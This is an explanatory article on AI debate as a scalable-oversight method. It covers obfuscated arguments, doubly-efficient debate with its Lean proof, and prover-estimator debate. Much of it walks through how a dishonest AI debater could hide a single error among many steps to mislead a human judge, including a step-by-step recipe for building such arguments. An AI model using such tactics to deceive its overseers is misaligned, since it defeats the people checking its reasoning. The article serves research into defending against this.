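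Barnes and Christiano use the example of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit product of two very large primes. Fermat's test is still easy, because it takes at most a few thousand multiplications. But the number's square root has 309 digits. If Alice splits the range up to the square root into a thousand intervals, each still contains more than 10^305 numbers. Bob can't try them all, and no known method lets an ordinary computer find the factors in a reasonable time. If he could always tell which half of a range contained a factor, he could factor the number with about a thousand such choices.

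Alice doesn't know the factors either. She only has to list the intervals and claim that each is empty, which takes no skill, so Bob would learn nothing from her internal activations.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat debate in practice, because an honest debater could probably convince the judge that a primality test is much easier to check than a search for factors. One reader asked why the judge couldn't verify every step of the honest argument. This seems a fair objection for a primality test, since each multiplication is routine and the proof of Fermat's theorem is short. Barnes and Christiano were more worried about subjects where the honest argument is also long and hard to check.

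### How to construct an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for obfuscated arguments. Alice starts with the answer she has to defend and picks a related subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim has to sound like something an honest debater would say and help her case if the judge accepts it. She then argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports her answer, repeating the process to defend each of these claims. After enough repetitions, either she is defending something true, or she has collected enough useful false assumptions to easily defend a false claim.

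The recipe is easiest to follow in formal logic. Let F be the false claim, and let A be any statement that has a 50 percent chance of being true as far as either debater can tell. Alice claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

If A is false, the first claim is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. So exactly one of the two claims is false, and finding out which is as hard as finding out whether A is true.

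To defend the first claim, she picks another such statement, B, and splits the claim into "if B, then A" and "if 'if B, then A' is true, then A is true". Suppose A is false. If B is true, the first part is false. If B is false, the first part is true and the second is false. She can split the claim about F in the same way. This gives four claims, of which exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Ten levels of splitting give 1,024 claims, each with less than a 0.1 percent chance of being false.

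Barnes and colleagues give a counting version of the problem. In the earlier debate about the number of primes below 16, Bob could always tell which of Alice's two counts was wrong. Suppose instead that both debaters know the total but can only estimate the counts for large parts of the range. Alice overstates the total by 8 and spreads the excess over the two halves, so that each count looks only slightly too high. Bob can't distinguish such a small excess from the error in his own estimate, so he has to guess, and the half he picks contains only about half of the excess. If it takes 20 halvings to reach intervals small enough to count exactly, there are about a million intervals, and only about 8 of them contain an error. Bob will very probably end at a correct count.

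### Guessing, and rejecting arguments nobody can check

In the AND version of the 729-fact example, Bob has a 1 in 729 chance of finding a single false fact by guessing. Exposing the error with 99 percent probability would therefore take about 3,400 debates. The judge checks one fact in each debate, so checking all 729 facts once would take less work.

Guessing works much better under the majority rule, where a lying Alice vouches for at least two false subclaims out of six at each step. Bob therefore picks a false one at least a third of the time, and reaches a false fact in at least one debate out of 27 on average. About 120 debates are enough to catch her with 99 percent probability. Barnes and Christiano accordingly make exceptions for arguments that stay correct unless they contain many errors, and for arguments short enough that random checks would find a single error.

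For everything else, we might tell the judge to reject any argument that nobody can fully check. This would stop Alice from winning with an obfuscated argument, but it would also defeat her when she is honest. Suppose all 729 facts are true and Bob is dishonest. He can say he is sure there is an error but can't find it, which is what an honest Bob says about an obfuscated argument. If the judge accepts this complaint, true claims lose and completeness fails, but always requiring Bob to name the error lets false claims win, so soundness fails.

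Checking a few facts doesn't settle the matter, because every fact is true if Alice is honest and 728 out of 729 are true if she is dishonest. An honest Alice could still win by convincing the judge that Bob would be able to find an error if there were one. But Bob may not be able to, Alice may not know whether he could, or she may know it only from experience that she can't put into an argument.

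Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, we can essentially trust only the conclusions that this debater has the resources to verify. Debate between polynomial-time debaters would then solve only problems in MA, the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a polynomial-length proof that a polynomial-time judge can check using coin flips. MA contains NP, and theorists expect it to be much smaller than PSPACE.

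The reasoning is simplest when every step of an argument has to hold. If Bob has no idea where the error is, his choices are no better than random, so the judge could replace them with coin flips. Barnes told Filan that it was less clear what happens when a claim can be true for any one of several reasons, and that the team wasn't sure it had all the theory right.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to have both debaters write out their complete arguments before the debate. Bob can then quote any passage that is contradictory or unsupported. When a reader proposed this, one of the researchers agreed that it works and said it was close to how they expected to run debate in practice. But the remedy works only for arguments short enough to write out. Barnes and Christiano point out that developers wouldn't need a complicated debate for those arguments, because they could train a model to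 imitate human checkers and have it read every step.

Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments often share two features that might otherwise identify obfuscated ones. The arguments are long, and an error in any one of many steps ruins them. They also don't match the way anyone would actually have reached the conclusion. An expert may reach an answer quickly by intuition, then have to construct a much longer argument for a judge who doesn't share that intuition. When the researchers began to lay out honest arguments for two of their physics questions, one already had around 30 claims with less than half of it worked out. To side with the honest debater on a single claim, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable.

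Another reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. One of the researchers called this the obvious next step, but expected the relevant evidence to be hard to present. For example, a physicist may feel that one approach will get messy and another will stay simple, based on experience with many earlier problems. Barnes told Filan that she might find an argument suspicious in a debate about mechanics, because energy arguments are usually simpler there than force arguments, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

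If developers can't identify the dishonest arguments, they could accept only arguments in which debaters can reliably find errors. Barnes and Christiano listed this as a possible direction, but believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are short enough or tolerant enough of errors to check by random search. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later took up the problem of limited debaters with doubly-efficient debate, and designed prover-estimator debate to avoid obfuscation.

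Barnes and Christiano were working on a remedy called imitative generalisation, which tries to justify what a model has learned from data without a step-by-step argument. Barnes illustrated it to Filan with pictures of dogs. If every husky in the training pictures stands in snow, an ordinary model may learn to recognise snow. In imitative generalisation, the system searches for written instructions that help people label the training pictures correctly and that seem plausible to them beforehand. "Label it a husky if there is snow" fits the pictures but sounds wrong, while a description of a grey, fluffy, wolf-like dog fits the pictures and sounds plausible. People then use the instructions to label new pictures, and a model learns from their labels.

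Debaters could refer to a body of knowledge of this kind when they have to defend an intuition. But for most subjects the instructions would be far too long for a person to read, and it might take another debate to decide whether they are plausible. Another problem is that a trivial instruction to copy the output of a large neural network would fit the data perfectly. People would have to give this instruction a low prior probability, and the system would need to find an understandable alternative that works about as well. Barnes said that she and Christiano had no version that seemed likely to work.

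In 2024, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explored a different remedy: catching Alice when she pretends to know something. In the factoring example, Bob multiplies two large primes of his choice and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. He already knows the answer because he chose the primes. If Alice confidently gives a wrong answer, he has shown that she can't really answer questions of this type. This works only if Bob can make up problems with known answers and Alice can't tell them from the real one.

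The researchers found problems where Bob can't do this. One is to find an input for which a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, produces one particular output. Constructing a solved example of this puzzle is as hard as solving it. A reader also objected that Alice's copy could say that it doesn't know. One of the researchers replied that this should count against Alice if Bob's problem is about as hard as the real one, but that they didn't know how to define "about as hard" usefully.

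### Amplification

Barnes and Christiano thought the problem also affects iterated distillation and amplification, a method Christiano proposed earlier. In this method, developers first train a model to imitate a person who answers simple questions. The person then works on harder questions with help from copies of the model, which answer subquestions. A new model learns to imitate the person and the copies together, and the process repeats. After several rounds, the model should give the answers that a large hierarchy of people would reach if each person could pass parts of a problem down to others.

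Amplification has no dishonest opponent, but it can still go wrong if someone divides a question into subquestions that the model can't answer. Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048 is prime, and the person asks a thousand copies of the model whether it has a factor in each of a thousand intervals. Every copy could reasonably answer "almost certainly not", and at most one of them would be wrong. The person combines the answers and concludes that the number is prime. One of the researchers explained in the comments on their 2020 post that, unless we check the whole hierarchy of subquestions, we can't always tell one like this from one that divides the question sensibly and gets the right answer.

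This mattered to Barnes and Christiano because they saw debate mainly as a way to study amplification. Barnes told Filan that she and Christiano mostly didn't expect developers to train systems with debate itself, although she thought Irving might. Debate was easier to test with people, because a hierarchy of 30 subquestions needs 30 people who don't know the whole context, while a debate about the same question needs two debaters and a judge.

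### How often such arguments would arise

Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had studied. Barnes was more cautious in the interview, saying that the team had "eyeballed" a number of these arguments and become convinced enough to move on, but that the finding was not firmly established. She wanted others to test whether people can tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. She would not be very reassured if people were bad at constructing obfuscated arguments, because training could make AI debaters much better at it.

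Readers of the 2020 post had similar doubts. One was surprised by the result, wondered whether it was specific to physics, and asked whether the team had shown its arguments to other experts to see if they could find the errors. One of the researchers replied that the team had not done so systematically. Another reader wasn't sure the problem would matter in practice and thought general methods for making AI systems robust might solve it.

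In the comments on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one reader pointed out that an obfuscated argument has to spread a small chance of error over a great many steps. This is easy with factors of large numbers, but it might be hard for other subjects, and debaters might be able to recognise when it is hard. The reader thought it might be difficult to invent a lie that doesn't soon contradict itself, even about something a model has learned from a huge number of examples, such as how to translate.

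One of the researchers replied that weak forms of the problem are probably common. If someone asks for the best of something, Alice may give the best answer she has found while knowing that more work might turn up a better one. In most such cases, Bob can win if he has more computing time than Alice. The judge could therefore run the debate twice, giving the extra time to a different debater each time, and see whether the verdict changes. Factoring is different because Bob makes no visible progress until he finds a factor, so a little more time doesn't help him. The researcher thought that ruling out the strong form of the problem would require showing that gaps this wide occur only in problems with further structure that a protocol could exploit.

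## Doubly-efficient debate: honest debaters limited to polynomial time

In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues limited debate to problems for which Alice can write out a complete computation and Bob has time to check every step. The honest debater then needs only polynomial time to beat even an opponent who uses exponential time. The judge does far less work than either debater and asks people very few questions.

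"Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debaters and the judge need less computation. The term comes from research on delegated computation, where a weak computer delegates a long calculation to a powerful but untrusted one and must check the result in much less time than the calculation took. That research normally uses a single powerful machine with no opponent, which raises the question of why debate needs Bob.

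### Why one AI is not enough

Two of the best-known theorems in complexity theory show how to check a single powerful machine, called a "prover". Shamir's 1992 theorem, usually called IP = PSPACE, needs only one unlimited prover to cover the same problems as the 2018 debate theorem. The PCP ("probabilistically checkable proofs") theorem covers NP. The prover rewrites an ordinary proof in a special code, and a judge who reads only three randomly chosen bits of it has a fixed chance of detecting a false claim. If these theorems held for computations that consult human judgement, developers could do without a second debater.

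Both theorems depend on turning logic into algebra. In Shamir's proof, true becomes 1, false becomes 0, "x and y" becomes x × y, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas give the right results for 0 and 1, but they can also be evaluated at other numbers. For example, "x or y" equals −7 when x = 3 and y = 5. Such values have no logical meaning, but they help the judge catch lies. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a lie about a single case changes the value at almost every other point, and a judge who tests one random point will probably notice.

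Suppose the computation asks a person whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. A computer stores this question as a string of 0s and 1s. For the algebraic check, the judge would need the person's answer to a version of the question with a number such as 17 in place of one of the bits, and no such question exists. If the person were a known program, the prover and the judge could turn the program into algebra too, but they can't do this with a black box.

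A cleverer proof would not help in general. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1994 paper by Richard Chang and co-authors, who proved that IP = PSPACE fails for almost every black box that gives random answers. The 729-fact example gives some idea of why. Suppose the claim is true only if a person would say yes to all 729 facts, and the facts have nothing to do with each other. A lying Alice says yes to everything. The 728 true answers contain no hint about the false one, so a judge without Bob has to ask about nearly all of them to be confident of catching her. With Bob's help, the judge asks about one. (As Chen and colleagues show, a single prover can still work if the result doesn't change when a few answers are wrong.)

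Adding a second prover who cooperates with the first doesn't help either. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved in 1991 that a judge who questions two provers separately can check every problem in NEXP, even if the provers agreed on their lies beforehand, but their proof also uses algebra and fails with a black box. Debate doesn't need algebra because Bob has an incentive to point out a false step, and the judge can check that step by asking a person.

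A result relativises if it remains true when everyone involved can consult the same black box. Chen and colleagues quote UK AISI's alignment team as saying that a result about interactive proofs "must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety. This is a rule of thumb for tasks where the judge is a person. If a program can check the answer, the algebraic methods that this rule excludes can be used, and they are often more powerful.

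### One disputed step

In the simplest version of doubly-efficient debate, people always give the same answer to the same question. The debate starts from a fixed set of instructions, M, which both debaters know. M might be the plan for reviewing studies on caffeine and learning, and some of its steps put a question to a person. Alice claims that M outputs "yes", and Bob denies it. The debate then has three moves:

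1. Alice writes out the whole computation. She gives the result of every step, and where M asks a person something, she gives her prediction of the answer.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong and points to the earlier results that it uses.
3. The judge reads only that step and those results. If the step asks a person something, the judge puts the question to a real person. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

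The proof that this works is short. If M outputs "yes", an honest Alice runs it once and writes down each step. Every step is right, so she wins whichever one Bob names. If M outputs "no", Alice's version ends with the wrong result, so it must differ from the real computation. The first step that differs does not follow from the steps before it. Bob runs M himself, compares the two versions and names that step.

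Let T be the number of steps in the computation and l the length, in bits, of each question to a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debaters need O(T log T) time, and that the judge needs O(l log T) time and O(1) queries to the human-judgement oracle. The O means "at most a constant multiple of", so the O(1) limit on queries does not grow with T. In this protocol, the judge makes at most one query. The factor log T appears because writing down a position in the computation takes about log₂ T bits, which is about 20 bits for a million steps.

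The time limit applies only to the honest debater. A dishonest Alice could spend 2^1000 steps searching for the most misleading computation, but any computation that ends in the wrong result contains a step that does not follow, and Bob can find it by checking T steps. A dishonest Bob with the same resources can't put an error into a correct computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as a precise version of the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, since honesty wins even when the liar can do exponentially more work. In the 2018 theorem, the honest debater might need an exponential search, but here the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem alone would take.

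*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses the example of Robert Moses, a New York official who held no elected office. Moses drafted state laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power, and legislators passed them without realising how much power they were granting. An AI system that drafts laws could insert similar phrases. In a debate, an equally capable opponent looks for such phrases, and people have to read only the passage the opponent disputes.

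In the 729-fact example, Alice writes down all 729 facts and the 91 claims that rest on them. Bob checks everything and names one error, and the judge spends ten minutes checking it instead of about 120 hours checking all the facts. Whether the claims follow the AND rule or the majority rule makes no difference, because Bob checks every fact and will find even a single false one.

### Sparing the judge from reading everything

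This protocol depends on a judge who can read selected parts of the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count this ability as part of cross-examination, along with Barnes and Christiano's original rule that a debater may question separate copies of the opponent. To apply that rule to language models, developers can run several copies or remove the earlier messages from one model's context before questioning it.

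If the judge must read the whole debate, Alice can't write out all T steps, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the halving game from the 2018 theorem, in which Alice describes the program's memory at one midpoint after another. If the program never uses more than S bits of memory, the judge needs O(S log T) time. The honest debaters still need O(T log T) time, and the judge still makes O(1) queries.

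For a program with a million steps and 10,000 bits of memory, the judge reads about 20 descriptions of the memory, or 200,000 bits. With cross-examination, the judge reads only what is relevant to one step. The debaters no longer need unlimited computation to play the halving game, because T is now polynomial. Bob reruns about T steps in the first round, half as many in the second, and so on, for a total of about 2T.

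For comparison, the best single-prover method Brown-Cohen and colleagues knew of takes time that grows with S² instead of S. It is also much more complicated, and it relies on the PCP theorem, so it fails when the computation consults people.

### When people disagree

People often give different answers to the same question. In the protocol's version for noisy judgement, each query represents a question to a randomly chosen person. If three quarters of people would say that a study has a clear flaw, the oracle answers "yes" with 75 percent probability, independently each time. M's output is therefore also random, and M outputs "yes" more than two thirds of the time if the claim is true and less than one third of the time if it is false.

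Alice can no longer write down the one correct computation, because there are many possible ones. If she could pick freely among them, she would choose an unusual run in which every answer happened to favour her. The protocol therefore makes her commit to a probability at each step, and both debaters contribute to the random choice that follows:

1. Alice states the probability that the step's result is "yes".
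2. Each debater asks a separate copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part of the sum.
3. If this number is no larger than Alice's probability, the result is "yes". Otherwise it is "no".
4. Bob can let the debate go on to the next step or stop it by objecting to Alice's probability.

Suppose Alice states a probability of 0.75 and the copies give 0.62 and 0.81. The sum is 1.43. Dropping the whole number leaves 0.43, which is below 0.75, so the result is "yes". As long as one of the copies picks its number at random, the outcome is random and a dishonest debater can't influence it.

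If Bob objects, the judge puts the question to many people and compares the share who say "yes" with Alice's probability. In the caffeine review, for example, Alice might leave out a study and state a probability of 0.75 that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, Alice wins if close to three quarters of the people find one, and loses otherwise. If Bob never objects, the last result in the computation decides the debate.

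### The Lipschitz condition

A dishonest Alice can still make every probability slightly wrong. The judge can only estimate a probability by asking people, and detecting a very small error would take more answers than the judge could feasibly collect. Over many steps, these small errors can add up and change the outcome. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require M to satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much the outcome can change for a given change in the oracle's probabilities.

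Let O be the real oracle and O′ any other. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every question x,

|P[M outputs "yes" on x with O] − P[M outputs "yes" on x with O′]| < K × (largest difference between O and O′ in the probability of "yes" to any one query).

If K is 2, for example, an error of up to one percentage point in every answer changes the outcome by less than two points. K can grow in proportion to T, the number of steps in the computation.

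Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the condition with a survey. If M calculates the average answer in a population, small errors in people's answers make little difference. If M instead determines whether the number of "yes" answers is odd, tiny errors can make the result unreliable. If all 1,000 people in a survey are certain to say "no", the number of "yes" answers is zero, which is even. If each person instead has a 0.1 percent chance of saying "yes", the number is odd 43 percent of the time, so K is more than 400. They argue that such a statistic is almost meaningless anyway, because one mistaken answer reverses it.

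But useful arguments can be sensitive too. In the AND version of the 729-fact example, suppose everyone agrees that every fact is true. If the probability of a "yes" falls to 99.9 percent for each fact, the chance that all 729 answers are "yes" is only 48 percent. K is then more than 500, so the protocol would need more queries than checking every fact would. Repetition can solve this problem when people nearly always agree. If M asks 31 people about each fact and accepts the majority answer, small changes in the probabilities hardly ever matter, and K falls to about 4. The debaters must make 31 times as many predictions, but the number of queries the judge needs depends on K, not on the length of the computation.

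Under this condition, the honest debaters need O(K²T log T) time. The judge needs O(K² + l log T) time and makes O(K²) queries. The judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. These bounds again hold against opponents with unlimited time. A majority vote over about 130 debates would raise the chance of a correct verdict to 99 percent.

The judge's margin of error depends on K. Let d be 150K, rounded up. Bob objects if his estimate differs from Alice's by at least 1/(2d). After an objection, the judge rules against Alice if the sample differs from her number by at least 1/(4d). Alice's undetected errors are then very probably smaller than 1/d at every step, so the Lipschitz condition limits their total effect on the outcome to less than 1/150.

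To get this precision, the judge takes 192d² ln 100 samples after an objection, where ln is the natural logarithm. Even with K = 1, this comes to about 20 million answers from people. The number does not grow with T, but no developer could pay for that many answers. Proofs of this kind can usually be tightened, and a practical version would accept errors larger than 1/600 in Alice's probabilities. It would still need thousands of answers to tell reliably whether 75 or 74 percent of people would say "yes".

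The saving also depends on K being small compared with the square root of T. If K² is as large as T, the judge asks roughly as many questions as the whole computation contains. The protocol is most useful when the computation is very long and K is small and stays the same as T grows.

### Letting Alice propose the solution

So far, the debaters have followed fixed instructions. In many tasks that developers care about, the AI system also has to come up with a plan and explain why it would work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cover these tasks with a version of debate in which Alice first supplies a witness, the complexity theory term for a proposed solution or proof. M then becomes a set of instructions for checking the witness.

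A researcher might simply ask whether caffeine improves learning in college students. Alice replies with a plan for reviewing the literature and a justification for each part of it. M consists of two instructions: first check that every part of the plan and its justification is clearly correct, then carry out the plan. The debate proceeds as before, and Bob can object to a step in the justification, such as a poor reason for leaving out short studies, or to a mistake Alice makes in carrying out the plan.

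This extends the theorems to NP and MA, with human judgement as part of the check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider these problems arguably the most important for safety, because an AI system will often propose a plan in ordinary language and then argue that the plan will have the desired effect. The bounds on the judge's time and number of queries are the same as without a witness, and the honest debaters still need only polynomial time.

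The debaters' time does not include the search for the witness. An honest Alice who already has a valid witness can defend it efficiently, but the theorem does not guarantee that she can find one. Without it, she has no winning strategy even when the correct answer is "yes". An honest Bob doesn't need a witness. If the correct answer is "no", every witness Alice could propose fails the check somewhere, and he only has to find the failure in the one she chose.

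### The computer-checked proof

Lean 4 is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, November 2023) announced a Lean proof of the theorem for noisy judgement. Irving described the theorem as fairly simple and the paper as "just a baby step". The researchers mainly wanted to learn Lean 4, but the project also gave them a basis for formalising later results.

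The Lean proof confirms that, under its definitions, the honest debater wins with the required probability. According to the project's documentation, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the proof counts each participant's queries to the oracle, which represents human judgement, but does not cover other computing time or memory. It therefore does not verify the O(l log T) part of the judge's running time.

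The formal version also differs slightly from the paper. It has a built-in random choice at each step, so it does not cover the procedure in which the debaters combine two random numbers. It applies the Lipschitz condition to one question at a time instead of all questions together, which makes the theorem slightly stronger. Some constants also differ, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust those in the Lean proof.

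Checking the proof by computer makes an error in it very unlikely, which is useful because the argument involves many small probabilities. But it can't show that the definitions fit the real world. The proof assumes that people's answers are independent random draws with fixed probabilities and that the debaters can sample from the same distribution. Only experiments could test these assumptions.

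### Why an error cannot stay hidden

An obfuscated argument works because it contains claims that nobody in the debate can check in time. In doubly-efficient debate, every step is small enough for a person to judge, and Bob can predict that judgement. The argument also has few enough steps for Bob to check them all, so he will find any error in Alice's argument.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that RSA-2048 is prime. If M tries every possible divisor, she has to write down more than 10^308 divisions and will never finish. If M runs Fermat's test, she has to write down a few thousand multiplications, and Bob can point out the false one. Either way, she can't just divide the range of possible divisors into a thousand intervals and declare each one free of factors.

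This would fail in the version with a witness, where she supplies her own argument, because M requires every step of the argument to be clearly correct. A person who can't tell whether an interval contains a factor should not accept the claim that it doesn't, so Bob can win by objecting to any of the thousand claims, even if he doesn't know where the factors are.

The same rule defeats some honest arguments. For example, a physicist may have a correct intuition that a calculation will stay simple, but someone without the same experience can't clearly see that it is correct. If Alice can't break the intuition into steps that people can judge, she can't use it, even if she is right. The protocol places the burden of proof on Alice, which avoids the dilemma over Bob's unspecific complaints.

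Barnes and Christiano concluded in 2020 that debate between polynomial-time debaters could solve only problems in MA. Doubly-efficient debate stays within this limit, since the version with a witness covers NP and MA. Its advantage is that it saves human time. A person working alone might need T judgements to check Alice's argument, but with Bob's help, the number of judgements needed does not depend on T.

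### Arguments too long to write out

Alice has to write out the entire argument, so the protocol loses the main advantage of recursive debate, which is that the debaters expand only one branch. Writing out all the facts is easy at three levels but impossible at 20. The theorem also excludes PSPACE problems that take exponentially many steps, which the 2018 theorem covers for debaters with unlimited computation.

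*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers the objection that some of what AI systems do can't be split into steps that people can judge. In its strongest form, this objection conflicts with the extended Church–Turing thesis, a widely held assumption that an ordinary computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human and AI reasoning are both computations, so a version of an AI system's reasoning that people can judge should be at most polynomially longer than the original.

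But a computation that is only polynomially longer can still be far too long. If the number of steps grows as n^100, even n = 10 gives 10^100 steps. A language model may also have learned, from an enormous amount of text, a quick way to solve a problem that a person could justify only by going back through that text. In that case, a guarantee of O(T log T) time is useless in practice, because T is the length of the person's justification.

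To study this case, the researchers added a second oracle, representing what the debaters have learned and people have not. It can answer some questions that the human-judgement oracle can't, and it returns "I don't know" for others. Each of its answers can in principle be expanded into a longer series of steps that people can judge. If a solution consults this oracle 1,000 times and each answer expands into 1,000 steps, the full human version has a million steps. In a debate with two levels, Alice writes out the 1,000 answers, Bob picks one, and she expands only that one, for a total of 2,000 steps. With five such levels, the debate takes 5,000 steps instead of 10^15.

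This brings obfuscated arguments back. Alice can give definite answers to 1,000 questions for which the second oracle returns "I don't know". If exactly one answer is wrong, neither debater knows which, and Bob has to expand all 1,000 to find it. The debaters again need a million steps, or 10^15 at five levels.

The post's suggested remedy, in which Bob tests Alice on problems he has already solved, would restore the saving only if he can produce suitable problems. The researchers looked for a general condition that would guarantee this, and considered assuming that every type of question also comes up in its opposite form. Bob could then choose a map and a route between two towns, and the route would be a solved example of either "is there a route of at most 100 km?" or "is there a route of more than 100 km that visits no place twice?" The first question is easy in general, but the second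 is as hard as any problem in NP. The researchers rejected the assumption because it would require debaters to deal with questions that no known algorithm can answer in a reasonable time.

Even when the full argument is short enough, the debaters must predict many human judgements. In the proof for noisy judgement, each honest debater estimates the probability at every step from 192d² ln(100T) simulated answers. With K = 1 and a million steps, this is about 80 million simulated answers per step. A model could state its estimate directly instead of simulating people, but the proof requires Alice's estimate to be accurate to within about 0.1 percentage points.

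Mistaken predictions could also lead Bob to the wrong step. If he misjudges 1 percent of the 729 facts, he will see about seven errors that do not exist. He can name only one step, so he may pick one of these and miss any real error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may overestimate the power of AI systems, because it assumes they can accurately predict human judgement on any query. They ask whether an approximately correct oracle would be enough for the debaters.

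Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed obfuscated arguments as future work in the slides for their 2024 talk at ICML, a machine learning conference. In their paper, they ask whether an intermediate model exists in which the honest debater always has an efficient strategy but nobody has to write out a complete argument that people could check. They returned to recursive debate to look for such a model in their later work on prover-estimator debate.

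## Prover-estimator debate: probabilities in place of finding the error

When an honest Bob faces an obfuscated argument, he knows that it contains an error but not where. In prover-estimator debate, he only has to give probabilities. Alice, the "prover", splits her claim into subclaims, as in ordinary recursive debate, and Bob, the "estimator", says how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then has to show where his estimates are wrong and in which direction, so she has to locate a mistake instead of Bob.

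*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the post that announced the protocol, gives the example of a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer can't say where, and the programmer probably can't either. A sensible reviewer would doubt the code anyway and ask for tests. Bob does much the same when he gives low probabilities to Alice's subclaims.

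The first version of the paper, from June 2025, had an error in its main theorem. This section follows the corrected version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in July 2026, except where it compares the two.

### How a debate runs

The majority version of the 729-fact example has three levels, and each true claim rests on nine subclaims, six of them true. The debate begins with Alice's answer to the main question, "yes" or "no". Bob states the probability that the answer is "yes". A random draw with that probability produces a "yes" or a "no", and Alice gets a small initial reward if it matches her answer. Each round then has five steps:

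1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into nine subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. One may make another more likely, so his estimates have to cover every combination of nine answers.
4. A random draw from these estimates gives nine answers, and the majority of them gives a result for the current claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. Alice's reward depends on the difference between this result and Bob's earlier probability. She gains if the difference is in the direction she named and loses if it is in the other direction. If she said "about right", she gets nothing.
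5. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round, where she can challenge Bob's probability for it.

Suppose Bob first gave a claim a 20 percent chance of being true, but his estimates for its subclaims imply 80 percent. If Alice said "too low", she gains, on average, 0.6 times the weight of the round.

After three rounds, a single fact is left. The judge checks it, and the judge's answer replaces the random draw. If the fact concerns Alice's own evidence, that evidence must come from a copy of her that has not seen the debate, so she can't adapt it to what Bob has said. Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's.

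Later rounds count for more. Each weight is ρ times the one before, where ρ measures how sensitive a claim is to errors in its subclaims. In this example ρ is 3. If the judge's final check has a weight of 1, the initial reward has a weight of 1/81 and the three rounds have weights of 1/27, 1/9 and 1/3.

### One hidden error among nine

Now take the AND rule, and suppose that exactly one of Alice's nine subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which.

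Bob says that the main claim is false and, without guessing where the error is, gives each of the nine subclaims an 8/9 chance of being true. He also says that exactly one of them is false, so the random draw never makes the main claim true. His estimates are consistent, and Alice can't gain in this round.

She can still pick a subclaim and say that 8/9 is too low. She gains 1/9 if the judge checks it and finds it true, and loses 8/9 if it is false. The first result is eight times as likely as the second, so her average gain is zero. Saying "too high" does no better. She doesn't get the initial reward either, because Bob gave the main claim no chance of being true.

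If the subclaims split twice more, Bob can do the same at every level. He assigns a probability of 728/729 to whichever fact Alice leads him to, and in nearly every debate he is off by only 1/729. With q subclaims at each of d levels, his estimate is off by 1/q^d. Nobody finds the error, and the judge probably sees a true fact, but Alice earns nothing for her false claim.

Bob can respond in the same way to the false claim that RSA-2048 is prime. He knows from Fermat's test that one of Alice's thousand intervals contains a factor, so he gives each interval a 99.9 percent chance of being empty. Alice could improve on these estimates if she knew something about where the factors are. For instance, people who choose primes for cryptography usually pick two of similar size, so the lowest intervals are almost certainly empty. But if Bob knows this too, he can raise his estimates for those intervals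 and lower the others.

A reader of the announcement therefore asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the protocol assumes both have the same heuristics, as copies of one model would. He thought Alice should not be able to hide things from a similar Bob who can also read her reasoning or context. He expected a much stronger or very different Alice to find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

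### Solvability and stability

To win when she is right, Alice needs to split the problem in a way that satisfies two conditions. One is solvability, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call provability. Alice must have a single strategy, within her computational limits, that correctly answers the main question, every subclaim in the argument and every fact it rests on. The strategy may fail on a small fraction γ of questions. Alice only has to be able to answer the subclaims in the argument she chooses, not every subclaim that anyone could invent.

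The other condition is stability. Take the correct answers to the q subclaims, and let random errors change some of them. The errors may follow any pattern, as long as no single answer is wrong with a probability above ε. The split is ρ-stable if, for every such pattern,

P[the result for the main claim is wrong] ≤ ρ × ε.

With six of nine subclaims true, at least two of the six have to change before the majority is lost. If each is wrong with probability ε, the average number of errors among the six is 6ε. A wrong result takes at least two errors, so its probability is at most 3ε. Bob can reach this limit by dividing the six into three pairs and making one pair wrong at a time, with probability ε for each pair, so ρ is 3.

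A single error makes an AND of nine true subclaims come out false. Bob can put an error in each subclaim with probability ε, but never in two at once, so the result is wrong with probability 9ε and ρ is 9.

A majority is not always stable. If only five of the nine subclaims are true, one error reverses the result and ρ is 5. If all nine are true, it takes five errors and ρ is 9/5, or 1.8. Li and colleagues give a value of 4 when two thirds of a large set of papers support a claim, while 50 supporting papers out of 99 give a value of 50. (They also found that ρ equals a quantity already known in the theory of queries, which a linear program can compute.)

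ρ depends on the answers to the subclaims as well as the rule that combines them. When exactly one of nine subclaims is false, an AND gives "no", and only a change to that subclaim can alter the result. Then ρ is 1, its lowest possible value. If Alice can point to a known error, she therefore has a very stable argument that a claim is false.

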